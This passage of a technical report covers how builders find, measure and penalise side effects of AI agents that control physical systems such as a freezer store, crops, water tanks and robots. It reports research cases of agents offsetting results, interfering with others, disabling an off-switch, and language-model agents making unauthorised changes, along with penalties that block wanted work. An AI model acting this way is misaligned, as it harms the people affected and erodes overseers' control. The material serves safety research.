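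| Swing the temperature up and down daily | Ice crystals grow and spoil the food's texture | Weeks | None | Core-temperature log and opened sample packs |
| Write a set-point while the breaker is off | No cooling, although the controller shows −18 °C | Hours | Full, if someone notices before the food warms | Current sensor on the compressor |
| Chill hard as soon as power is cheap | Supply cable overheats if vans start charging at the same moment | Minutes to hours | Cable cools; damage to insulation stays | Current meter on the building's supply |
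| Chill hard at night | Outdoor fans blow noise and hot air at the flats behind | Seconds | Fans can stop; lost sleep does not come back | Sound meter, or a phone number for neighbours |

STPA identifies the core temperature and the breaker, because the agent lacks feedback on both that it needs to meet its responsibilities. The comparison with the simulator adds the compressor starts, because the reward omits repair costs. Walking round the building adds the cable and the neighbours, which don't appear in a diagram of the refrigeration controls.

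The delay column matters for scoring the agent. An agent that learns from one day's bill would get no information about wear or ice crystals, even if the store installed every sensor in the table.

### What two published systems leave out

#### Fifteen variables for a wheat field

Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026), in *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, had a group of language-model agents manage simulated wheat through a season of 241 days. The agents received 15 variables:

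- sunlight, air temperature, rainfall and the number of days elapsed;
- soil moisture and the total irrigation so far;
- the nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium available to the plants, and the total of each applied so far;
- the crop's stage of development, whether growth had finished, and the weight of the grain.

Kaushik and colleagues chose farming partly because fertiliser and irrigation can't be undone. The agents could do nothing or apply one of four amounts of nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium or water, which made 17 possible actions.

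The list has no variable for effects outside the field, such as nitrate in the groundwater, nitrous oxide in the air, or the level of the well that supplies the water. The results indicate how large these effects could be. A conventional policy, trained by reinforcement learning in the same simulator, applied 554 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare and harvested 5,976 kilograms of grain. Wheat grain is roughly 2 per cent nitrogen, so the harvest would have removed about 120 kilograms. More than 400 kilograms went into straw, soil, water or air. When Kaushik and colleagues moved that policy to a different location, soil and weather year, it applied 632 kilograms and harvested 110 kilograms of grain, which would contain about two kilograms of nitrogen.

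The language-model agents applied only 68 and 98 kilograms in the two settings and harvested 4,152 and 6,519 kilograms, respectively. On a real farm, applying so little would probably also have reduced pollution, but the agents could not have learned this from anything they read.

One agent reviews each proposed amount, a fixed program rejects invalid actions, and another agent evaluates the outcome and advises the rest. None of these checks uses readings from outside the field, so none would detect a polluted well. A register would add a row for nitrogen that washes below the roots, with a soil-water sampler as the sensor. For a rougher estimate without new hardware, the builder could take the total nitrogen applied, subtract what the soil still holds and what a crop of that weight normally absorbs, and treat a large remainder as a warning.

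The simulator may also omit effects. *WOFOSTGym* (Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern, 2025) describes crop growth as a function of carbon dioxide, sunlight and temperature, limited by water and the three nutrients. That description does not include disease or wind. Heavily fertilised wheat is more prone to mildew and to falling over, so a policy that applies 554 kilograms may look better in simulation than it would in a field.

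#### Six packet counts for two water tanks

Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained an agent to defend an industrial network against intruders. (OT stands for operational technology, the computers that run physical processes.) Their test network is a software replica with three supervisory computers and two controllers that each run a water tank. Every 30 seconds the agent receives six counts of data packets on different parts of the network. It then either does nothing or resets one computer, one tank's process, or everything.

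Packet counts can reveal an intruder, but they carry little or no information about water. Le and Stadler's model also doesn't include a water level. A tank is either "normal" or "corrupted", and a reset immediately makes it normal by definition. The cost function adds 10 for each step that a tank is corrupted and 3 for resetting its process, regardless of what is happening in the tank.

A simple rule that Le and Stadler use for comparison multiplies the estimated probability of corruption by 10 and considers a reset when the result exceeds the reset's penalty of 3, so it tolerates a probability of up to 0.3. Suppose the controller runs a real tank that is nearly full with its inlet valve open. The tank may overflow if the valve stays open while the controller restarts. Adding a penalty of 40 for the spill would raise the threshold to 43, and since the score cannot exceed 10, the rule would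 never reset the controller. If the tank were half full and the valve shut, a penalty of 3 might be fair, even though the packet counts could be the same in both cases.

The best learned agent performed almost as well as one that could see the full state of the system, which is a good result for detecting intruders. But that "full state" consists only of the attacker's progress and the two-valued condition of each tank, so an agent can match this benchmark and still know nothing about overflow. Le and Stadler state that they have not yet considered operational safety, and they plan to add safety constraints and move to an industrial testbed. The consequence, as Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, is that "the plant absorbs the outage" when the agent decides to restart a running process.

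The register would need at least one row for each tank process, listing level and valve position as the readings to add. Resetting everything should also have its own row, because two tanks that restart together may use the same pump or drain.

### How complete the list can be

No list of this kind is ever complete, so an agent that relies on one will be safe only against the harms somebody thought of. The procedure will miss any loss that no stakeholder mentioned and any physical mechanism that nobody in the room understands. It can also miss effects that arise only when many sites act together, if the analyst draws the boundary around one of them. The list also goes out of date whenever someone changes the equipment.

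The evidence favours STPA over other ways of making a list, but it is thin. Leveson and Thomas, who developed the method, write that in every evaluation STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, in much less time.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner tested STPA independently in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015). They divided 21 students into three groups, and each group analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each. The methods were STPA; failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts consider how each component could fail and what would follow; and fault tree analysis (FTA), in which they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it.

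| Method | Average share of safety requirements reported | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.60 | 94 minutes |
| FTA | 0.231 | 0.30 | 88 minutes |

STPA produced about a third more requirements than FMEA and nearly twice as many as FTA. It also took the longest, which contradicts the claim that it takes less effort, at least for beginners.

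The first column gives each method's share of the requirements that at least one group reported, not its share of all hazards, so anything that every group missed does not count. The three shares add up to exactly 1. Either no two methods ever found the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted duplicates separately, in which case the column compares the lengths of the lists. In both cases, the experiment supports choosing STPA over the other two methods but doesn't show how much STPA misses. The participants had little experience of safety analysis, and none of the systems was an AI agent.

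A builder can roughly estimate how many effects are missing by having two teams make registers independently. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. If one team lists 12 effects, the other lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The teams have found 14, so about one is missing. The estimate is probably too low, because engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same things. The underestimate will be smaller if one team includes the people who repair the compressor and unload the lorries.

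## How to measure and penalise side effects

Once a builder has an effects register, each effect needs a number that the agent can weigh against its task. Research on this problem began with a more ambitious aim: a general penalty for disturbing the world, so that designers would not have to list effects at all. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract such a penalty from the reward at every step:

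total reward = *r* − λ *d*(*s*, *b*)

Here *s* is the current state and *b* is the *baseline*, the state of the world from which the agent's effect is measured. The function *d* measures how far *s* departs from *b*, and λ is the penalty per unit of departure.

A penalty for irreversible changes is more flexible than a ban. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, so a ban would prevent it from making one. With a penalty, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the reward for crossing a room a few seconds faster does not outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase.

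### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. It works when nothing else changes, but it penalises the agent for changes that other people cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant in which a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer. With a starting-state baseline and a penalty for lost options, the agent took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it. They call this *interference*. In the frozen-food store, such an agent would have a reason to stop customers from buying the stock.

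Measuring side effects against the starting state can also hide damage to other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent create a database table, and another user then added a row to it. Dropping the table erased that row but made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a penalty based on the starting state would be zero.

An *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in another task, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase is broken in the inaction baseline, so an intact vase counts as a departure from it. In several of the experiments, the agent lifted the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. Undoing the good done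 by the task in this way is called *offsetting*.

A *stepwise inaction baseline* compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalised once, when it lifts the vase, and gains nothing by putting it back. But the comparison can miss delayed effects: if the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks several steps later, the baseline for that later step also includes the broken vase, so the agent isn't penalised for the break. The usual remedy is to simulate what follows from the action and from inaction, assuming the agent does nothing more in either case, and compare the outcomes.

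Even this remedy misses some effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, but from then on a broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. They therefore recommend running the inaction baseline from the start. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that this baseline allows all offsetting, while the earlier remedy discourages even the useful kind. They suggest using a causal model of the task to separate its intended consequences, which the agent should leave alone, from incidental changes such as the open door, which it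 should undo.

Measuring side effects against a baseline of doing nothing assumes that doing nothing is harmless. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so the agent gets no extra penalty for spilling coffee over the seats. Similarly, if "doing nothing" in the store means switching off the refrigeration, the food thaws in the baseline and the agent isn't penalised for thawing it. A better baseline is the ordinary thermostat holding −18 °C, simulated from the start of the day. The penalty should then exclude changes in the electricity bill, or the agent would be penalised for the savings it is meant to make.

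### Measuring the departure

One way to measure *d* is to ask how hard it would be to return to the baseline. The trouble is that every irreversible change then costs the same, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead counts how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let *R*(*x*, *y*) be the reachability of state *y* from state *x*: the expected value of γ^*N*, where *N* is the number of steps the best policy needs to get there. It is 1 if the agent is already at *y* and 0 if it can never arrive. Then

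*d*(*s*, *b*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ_*y* max(*R*(*b*, *y*) − *R*(*s*, *y*), 0),

where |*S*| is the number of states and the sum runs over all of them. Krakovna and colleagues tested this on a board where a box blocks the way to a goal. Pushing the box aside and pushing it into a corner are both irreversible, but a box in a corner can never move again, so the second push puts more states out of reach. An agent with the relative penalty took the slightly longer route that kept the box movable. One that only measured the difficulty of returning to the baseline pushed the box into the corner.

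Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions and penalises any change in how well it could pursue them:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ_*i* |*Q_i*(*s*, *a*) − *Q_i*(*s*, ∅)|

*Q_i*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent could still earn on goal *i* after action *a*, and ∅ means doing nothing. Dividing the sum by Σ_*i* *Q_i*(*s*, ∅) makes its size independent of the units of the extra rewards. The result is then multiplied by λ. The extra goals can be random, because breaking a machine hampers many goals at once, probably including whatever the designers wanted but failed to specify.

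The penalty counts gains as well as losses because some gains are dangerous. An agent that disables its off-switch keeps its ability to pursue every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it. In a test on five small boards, attainable utility preservation got the best outcome on all five, while relative reachability failed on two. Under relative reachability, the agent disabled the off-switch on one board and put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt on the other. Turner and colleagues trace these failures to the inaction baseline and to counting only losses, and they expect relative reachability to pass with their design choices. The experiment is better evidence for those choices than for measuring the agent's ability to achieve goals instead of its ability to reach states.

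One reason to care about side effects is that somebody may later want to use the same surroundings for something else. The *future-tasks* method, by Krakovna and colleagues, therefore gives the agent an extra reward for each possible later task it could still complete. Used alone, this reward encourages interference. For example, it gives the agent an incentive to stop a customer eating a dish, because an eaten dish is no use for later tasks. To prevent this, the method also simulates a second agent that has followed the baseline policy, and gives credit for a task only once both agents have completed it. If the real agent needs *n* steps and the simulated one *n*′, the credit is min(γ^*n*, γ^*n*′).

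In a deterministic environment, this method creates the same incentives as relative reachability. It mainly adds a justification and a precise definition of when an extra reward encourages interference. An extra reward does so if some policy earns more of it than the baseline policy does when the task reward is set to zero. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode when the agent computed the extra reward exactly.

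| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase in the way | Box | Two boxes and two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact method ran out of memory on a board with three boxes. A neural network that estimated the extra reward could handle that board, but the agent still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three when it received no extra reward.

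In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die by themselves. They used a single extra goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. Across four tasks, their agent caused between 28 and about 75 per cent of the side effects that the same learning algorithm caused without a penalty. A cruder penalty on every cell that differed from the starting state led to fewer side effects in two tasks where little else changed, but the agent usually earned no reward with it in the task where new cells appeared at random. A store is more like that task, because deliveries and customers also change it independently of the agent.

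### Side effects of language-model agents

Recent work on language-model agents mostly uses rules about which tool calls are acceptable instead of measuring distances between states. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines a side effect as any change the agent made without the user's permission. In its tests, eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, worked through 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. They made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question before changing anything. Without the ambiguous tasks, the rate among successful runs falls to 4.1 per cent.

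The benchmark's checker replays the agent's changes on a record of the software, so it can detect an email sent to the wrong person but not a physical effect. The store's agent has permission to change the set-point, so the checker would record no damage if the agent raised it to −14 °C, however warm the pallets were.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, label each tool by whether it only computes, reads, writes or destroys, and list the resources it touches. They choose between "write" and "destroy" by the consequence. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it, even though the mailbox only gains a message. An agent must get the user's confirmation before any destructive call. A builder could extend this to equipment, but someone has to know the physical consequence first. The store's set-point tool should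 be labelled "destroy" whenever the change could thaw food, although a programmer would naturally label it "write". Its list of resources should include the food and the compressor.

### Why a penalty on the interface state misses omitted effects

The penalties above assume that the agent, or the program that computes its reward, can tell the relevant states apart. A builder who has only the interface state must calculate *d*(obs(*s*), obs(*b*)), where obs(*s*) is the interface state that *s* produces. Suppose the agent has changed the real world from *b* to *s*, but both produce the same interface state *o*. The penalty is then *d*(*o*, *o*), and each method compares a quantity with itself:

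- relative reachability gives max(*R*(*o*, *y*) − *R*(*o*, *y*), 0) = 0 for every *y*;
- attainable utility gives |*V_i*(*o*) − *V_i*(*o*)| = 0 for every goal *i*, where *V_i* is the most the agent could earn on that goal;
- the future-tasks method gives full credit, because the agent and the baseline appear equally able to do every task.

A larger weight doesn't help, since λ × 0 is 0.

The smallest example has two real states, with the food intact in one and thawed in the other, and the air at −18 °C in both. Intact food can stay intact or thaw, so both states are reachable from "intact" and their reachabilities are 1, ignoring the discount for time. From "thawed", the reachability of "intact" is 0 and that of "thawed" is 1. If the baseline is intact and the agent has let the food thaw, relative reachability on the real states is

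½ [max(1 − 0, 0) + max(1 − 1, 0)] = 0.5.

The interface has only one state, "air at −18 °C", which is reachable from itself, so the penalty is max(1 − 1, 0) = 0.

If the penalty discounts for time, the agent incurs some penalty while the set-point is at −14 °C, because the air is warmer than the baseline. But the penalty is the same whether the pallets arrived cold or warm, and it stops accruing once the air is back at −18 °C. Including past readings in the penalty helps only if those readings differ between the two cases. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, point out that learning from feedback has the same weakness, because an agent whose state contains only what its task requires may lack the features it needs to learn when a side effect occurs.

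### Making omitted effects count

#### Proxy variables

The most direct fix is to add a variable for each effect listed in the register. Where no sensor can measure an effect, the builder can use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that changes with it. For example, the number of compressor starts is a proxy for wear, and higher than usual energy use is a proxy for warm food.

A proxy for an irreversible effect has to include a record of the past. Power demand returns to normal once thawed food has frozen again, so a penalty based on the current reading would then disappear. A stored value such as "highest estimated core temperature since delivery" does not fall when the food refreezes, so it distinguishes the two states in the example. With this value added to the interface state, relative reachability has the correct value of 0.5.

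Some proxies are easy to price. If a compressor costs 6,000 euros and lasts for 100,000 starts, each start costs 6 cents. If a schedule causes 40 more starts a day than the ordinary thermostat, the builder should subtract 2.40 euros a day from the agent's reward. The builder should also set a price or a limit for food temperature, because otherwise the agent could avoid starts by letting the room warm up for longer between runs.

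#### Limits on actions

A limit on the size and duration of actions can help even when the agent cannot read the effect at all. Suppose that food warms or cools in proportion to the difference between its temperature and the air's, with a time constant of 20 hours. If the agent may raise the air temperature by at most 4 °C for at most 4 hours, the core ends up warmer than it would have been under the ordinary thermostat by no more than

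4 × (1 − e^(−4/20)) ≈ 0.7 °C.

The formula doesn't include the food's starting temperature, so the limit holds whether pallets arrived cold or warm. A pallet at −11 °C would reach about −11.5 °C instead of −12.3 °C. That pallet is still too warm, because the limit restricts only what the agent adds. The estimate also fails near the melting point, where heat melts ice instead of raising the temperature. A separate limit on the number of set-point changes per day would restrict wear in the same way.

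#### Performance slack

Some effects are hard to express in money. For these, a builder can decide how much task performance the agent may give up, an amount that Saisubramanian and colleagues call *slack*. If *V*\* is the value of the best plan for the task and *V*^π the value of the plan under consideration, the agent may use any plan for which

*V*\* − *V*^π ≤ δ,

where δ is the slack. Among these plans it picks the one with the least severe side effects. The owner of the store could accept a loss of 20 euros a week in savings to keep the fans quiet at night, without deciding what an hour of a neighbour's sleep is worth.

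Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that this method is unsuitable for safety-critical harm, because the agent still puts its task first. If the slack is 20 euros and the only plan that keeps the food frozen costs 25 euros in lost savings, the agent will choose a plan that thaws the food, so food temperature needs a fixed limit instead.

#### Changing the surroundings

A person can also prevent harm by changing the agent's surroundings, which works even if the agent has no variable for the effect. In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's main example, a robot pushing a box dirties a rug, so a person moves the rug. They score each change by the reduction in the side-effect penalty minus the cost of the change, and reject any change that would stop the agent from doing its task within the slack. The store could keep warm deliveries in a separate freezer, outside the agent's control, until their cores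 are cold.

### Setting the weight

Suppose one plan saves 50 euros and thaws the food, with a penalty of 0.5, while another saves 30 euros and has no penalty. The agent prefers the second plan when

50 − 0.5λ < 30, or λ > 40.

The plans tie when the weight λ is exactly 40. If the builder computes the penalty from the interface state, the first plan scores 50 − 0 × λ = 50 and wins at every weight.

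A weight of 40 is only the point at which this one choice changes. With a weight of 41, the agent treats thawed stock as a loss of 20.50 euros, so it would still thaw everything to save 60 euros. If the stock is worth 2,000 euros, the weight should be 2,000 / 0.5 = 4,000.

Relative reachability is awkward to convert into money when there is more than one thing to lose. Ten pallets, each intact or thawed, have 1,024 possible states. Thawing one pallet puts half of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Thawing a second raises the penalty to 0.75 and a third to 0.875, so the third adds only a quarter as much as the first, although it is worth the same. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, which could come from human feedback. For effects already in the register, pricing each pallet directly is simpler.

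Without a price, builders often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful, as Turner and colleagues propose. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be narrow, so that one step takes the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language-model agents and adjust the weight during operation:

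λ_next = λ + η(ℓ − α),

where ℓ is the loss observed after the last action, α is the tolerated average loss and η sets the size of each adjustment. Harm raises the weight and harmless steps lower it. If nobody measures the food, however, ℓ stays at zero while it thaws, and the weight falls by ηα at every step. The losses fed into this rule must therefore come from measurements that include the omitted effects.

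### Penalties that block wanted changes

The main criticism of general penalties is that they discourage all change, including change that people want. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It would choose a process that emits a little poison over one that emits a lot of oxygen. If it found a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost, the penalty would discourage that too. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't solve the problem, because a weight high enough to prevent the poison would also shut down the plant.

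Experiments support part of this criticism. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues found that the agent stopped moving when the weight was too high. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a related kind of caution on language-model agents in simulated customer service. Before each call that changes something, the program looks for a sequence of calls that would undo it, scores the sequence by its weakest step and blocks the call if the score is below 0.8. Across six models and three types of business, average task reward rose in only eight of 18 combinations. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, improved from 0.29 to 0.47 on airline tasks. The larger Qwen3.5-27B got worse in all three businesses, falling from 0.38 to 0.17 in retail. Kang and colleagues note that task reward does not measure prevented harm, so these figures show only how the caution affected task performance.

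Defenders of general penalties point out that caution does not always reduce performance. In the SafeLife task with randomly appearing cells, the agent with the attainable-utility penalty earned 11 per cent more reward than the agent without it. Designers can also choose the extra goals so that toxic waste affects them and oxygen does not. Lindner and colleagues accept this, but note that the designer then has to specify what is valuable, which the general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Counting only losses would leave the agent free to make improvements, but would have the off-switch problem. More practically, Lindner and colleagues propose treating a high penalty as a reason to ask a person instead of as a deduction, so that a wanted change can go ahead once someone approves it.

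The case for a general penalty is even weaker for omitted effects. Such a penalty can cover harms nobody listed, but only if they change something the agent or its reward program can read. The store's owner would benefit more from a penalty for each compressor start and a firm limit on core temperature, neither of which penalises the agent for cooling a warm delivery faster than the old thermostat did. A small general penalty could still be useful alongside them, for unexpected changes in the readings the agent already has.

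## How to build simulators that expose physical consequences

A price on each compressor start has no effect during training if the simulator doesn't count starts. The builder therefore has to put the quantities from the effects register into the simulator before tuning anything else. For the food in the frozen-food store, one equation is enough to begin with. If τ is the time constant, which the earlier estimate put at 20 hours, every 15-minute step changes the core temperature by

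Δ*T*_food = (0.25 / τ)(*T*_air − *T*_food).

A pallet at −11 °C cools by about 0.04 °C per step in air at −14 °C, and by about 0.09 °C in air at −18 °C. To track compressor starts, the simulator needs a counter and a time step of a few seconds, short enough to follow the thermostat's switching.

New equations add unknowns, such as the true value of τ for this store's pallets. Most well-tried ways of making a simulator more accurate only improve the variables it already has.

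### Fitting parameters to measurements

*System identification* means choosing a simulator's parameters so that its predictions match recordings of the real system. The builder records states *x*ₜ and commands *u*ₜ and looks for the parameters θ that minimise

Σₜ ‖*x*ₜ₊₁ − *f*(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ; θ)‖²,

where *f* is the simulator's prediction of the next state. This repairs wrong values in equations that already have roughly the right form.

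Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, applied it to walking robots in four steps:

1. The robot moves about under existing controllers while the team records its motion.
2. A program cuts the recordings into clips of varying length. It puts the simulated robot in the starting position of each clip and replays the recorded commands.
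3. The program tries many sets of parameters at once (the body's mass, balance and inertia, and the limits of the motors) and moves its search towards the sets whose simulated motion stays closest to the recording.
4. Using these estimates, it works out which new commands would reveal most about the parameters. The robot carries them out, and the program fits the parameters again.

The team then trained policies in the fitted simulator and ran them on real robots. The table gives the error in each task relative to a simulator with standard settings.

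| Task on the real robot | Standard settings | Wide randomisation | Fitted parameters | Fitted again with targeted recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump forward | 1.00 | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Jump and turn | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Follow a set velocity | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Tilt the body as commanded | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Follow a set velocity (humanoid) | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.87 | not tested |

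The headline improvement of 42 to 63 per cent applies to the first three tasks. In the tilting task, the error fell by 27 per cent, and nearly all of that reduction came from the targeted recordings. Sobanbabu and colleagues think the first recordings hardly exercised the parameters that matter for tilting.

The store has the same difficulty in an extreme form. If the air and the food have both been at −18 °C for months, the equation predicts no change for any value of τ, so even years of such data can't be used to estimate τ. The builder has to disturb the system deliberately, for example by putting a probe in a test pack and raising the air to −14 °C for four hours. If the core warms by 0.73 °C, τ is about 20 hours. If it warms by 1.4 °C, τ is about 9 hours.

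### Training across many parameter values

Some parameters are hard to measure, and others change from day to day. *Domain randomisation* draws new values for them in each training run, from a range meant to include the real ones, and trains the policy to get the best average score across that range. This keeps the policy from depending on one particular value. Builders also randomise images by varying the lighting, textures and camera positions.

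Wide ranges can make a policy perform worse, because it must also handle machines that don't exist. In the table above, widening the ranges made the real robot worse at four of the five tasks, and its forward jump was 75 per cent less accurate. Too much variation can also make training unstable. Da and colleagues describe a common remedy, which is to start with narrow ranges and widen them as the policy improves.

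Randomising known parameters does not add a variable that the simulator lacks. The newsletter *Randomize, Identify, or Dream* (2026) gives the example of a humanoid robot whose ankle bushing has worn by 0.2 millimetres after 1,200 hours. A policy trained with many values of joint friction can walk on that ankle because the worn joint's friction falls within the training range. But if the simulator draws friction at random and nothing the robot does changes it, the policy can't learn that stamping wears out ankles, so it goes on damaging them.

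The builder of the store's simulator could likewise vary the insulation, the outdoor temperature and the price of electricity across a million simulated stores. If none of those stores contains food, letting the air warm during the evening peak saves money in every one.

### A robot that overheated after 19 minutes

In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) measured how much a variable missing from a simulator can matter. They trained a policy for a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, in a simulator whose mechanical parameters they had fitted to the real machine, and randomised the load on its back from 0 to 5 kilograms. With a 5-kilogram load, the real robot walked at one metre per second for 19 minutes and then shut down because a motor had overheated. The reward already discouraged high and uneven mechanical power, a rough proxy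 for heat, but nothing in training represented motor temperature.

The team then built a thermal model with 13 temperatures, one for each of the 12 motors and one for the body. A motor gains heat mainly in proportion to the square of its torque and loses it to the air and to neighbouring parts. The team fitted the model to two recordings, each more than four hours long.

Temperature readings alone cannot determine the scale of such a model, because doubling every heat source, heat capacity and rate of heat loss leaves the predicted temperatures unchanged. The team therefore measured electrical power first and used it to fix three parameters. A fit without this step estimated the robot's idle power at 18 watts, when the measured figure was 44. The finished model predicted motor temperatures with an average error below 1 °C on 21 recordings not used in fitting, some of them from a second robot.

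Adding temperature to the reward directly would have taught the policy little, because a training episode lasts seconds and a motor takes tens of minutes to heat up. An extra 10 watts of heat raises a motor's temperature by about half a degree in 20 seconds. It raises the temperature at which the motor eventually settles by about 20 degrees. Ségas and colleagues therefore penalised the settling temperature. At that point heat gained equals heat lost, so the temperatures solve a small set of linear equations,

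**A** *T* = *b*,

where **A** and *b* depend on the torques and joint speeds averaged over about a second of walking. The penalty puts most of its weight on the hottest motors, since a single hot motor shuts the robot down.

With this reward, the robot carried the same load for 174 minutes and 10 kilometres, until its battery ran out. Its hottest motor was still 14 °C below the shutdown threshold, although the room was 4 °C warmer than in the baseline run. On a factory circuit with stairs and no load, the robot overheated after 25 laps with the baseline policy but completed 47 on one battery with the new policy.

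The result doesn't isolate the benefit of the thermal reward. The team also removed three other terms from the reward, including one on body height, and the new policy walks on straighter legs, which reduces torque on the motors. In simulation, a simple penalty on squared torque achieved most of the temperature reduction. With a 5-kilogram load, the baseline's hottest motor would have settled at 131 °C, compared with 80 °C under the torque penalty and 72 °C under the thermal reward. The endurance runs on the real robot did not test the torque penalty.

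An earlier design, in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026), gives the policy the motor temperatures as an input. Ségas and colleagues' policy doesn't need temperature as an input because the heat comes from the robot's own steps, and a gentler gait is better whether the motors are hot or cold.

The store is different because warm pallets come from outside. Suppose the simulator now contains food and the builder randomises its temperature on arrival, but the agent still has no reading that tells warm pallets from cold ones. Raising the set-point saves 6 euros an evening, but on one evening in 50 it spoils a pallet worth 2,000 euros. Spoilage would average 40 euros an evening, so the trained agent never raises the set-point. This keeps the food safe but gives up 6 euros on each of the other 49 evenings, when raising the set-point would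 have done no harm. To recover that money, the agent needs a sensor or a way to infer the food's temperature from past readings.

Wear is harder to model than heat because it takes months to measure. *Olaf* (2025), which describes a walking robot that imitates the animated snowman, uses a thermal model to prevent overheating and a separate reward to soften the robot's footsteps. The team expects softer steps to reduce wear as well, but the effect it reports is less noise.

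### Learning a correction from real data

Sometimes the equations themselves are wrong and nobody knows the right ones. The builder can then keep the simulator and add a learned correction, often called a *residual model*:

next state = *f*(*s*, *a*) + *g*(*s*, *a*).

Here *f* is the simulator and *g* is usually a neural network. The builder feeds recorded states and commands to the simulator, subtracts its predictions from what really happened, and trains *g* to predict the difference. Other versions correct the command before it reaches the simulator. Builders also call this *grounding* the simulator.

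Sobanbabu and colleagues warn that learned corrections can overfit the motions in the recordings. Their own correction is a formula with few parameters. Simulators usually assume that a motor delivers whatever torque the controller requests. Real motors fall short at high torque, so the team used

delivered torque = κ tanh(requested torque / κ).

If κ is 20 newton-metres, a request for 5 newton-metres of torque yields 4.9, and a request for 40 yields only 19.3. With a separate κ for the hip, thigh and calf motors, the real robot's error was 45 per cent lower in the forward jump and 24 per cent lower in the turning jump than with no correction. With one κ for all motors, the error fell by 26 per cent in the forward jump but rose by 17 per cent in the turning jump. Multiplying every request by a constant raised the error by 30 per cent in the forward jump and 54 per cent in the turning jump.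 A correction of the wrong shape can therefore make errors worse even after it has been fitted to real data.

Corrections also can't account for conditions that the interface state omits. *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lin and Sun, 2025) describes a robot that walks on snow and on dry ground. Its readings are the same on both, but it moves differently because the friction differs. Suppose it slips 4 centimetres per step on snow and not at all on dry ground, and half the recordings come from each. A correction that minimises squared error will predict a slip of 2 centimetres, which is wrong on both surfaces. Lin and Sun's remedy is to add a variable for the hidden condition, so that the two surfaces become different states.

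In the store, a correction fitted to the air sensor would average over days with and without warm pallets. It could make the simulated air temperature more accurate, but the simulator still couldn't show food thawing because it doesn't model the food.

### Keeping a digital twin synchronised

Fitting happens once, but equipment keeps changing. Frost builds up on the cooling coil, and someone replaces a door seal. A digital twin follows such changes by repeating a short cycle:

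1. The twin predicts the next reading from its current estimate of the state.
2. It compares the prediction with the sensor. The difference is the *residual*.
3. It moves each estimated variable by a fraction of the residual, with a larger fraction for variables that the sensor measures well.
4. Over days or weeks, someone or some program fits the slow parameters again, such as the efficiency of a frosted coil.

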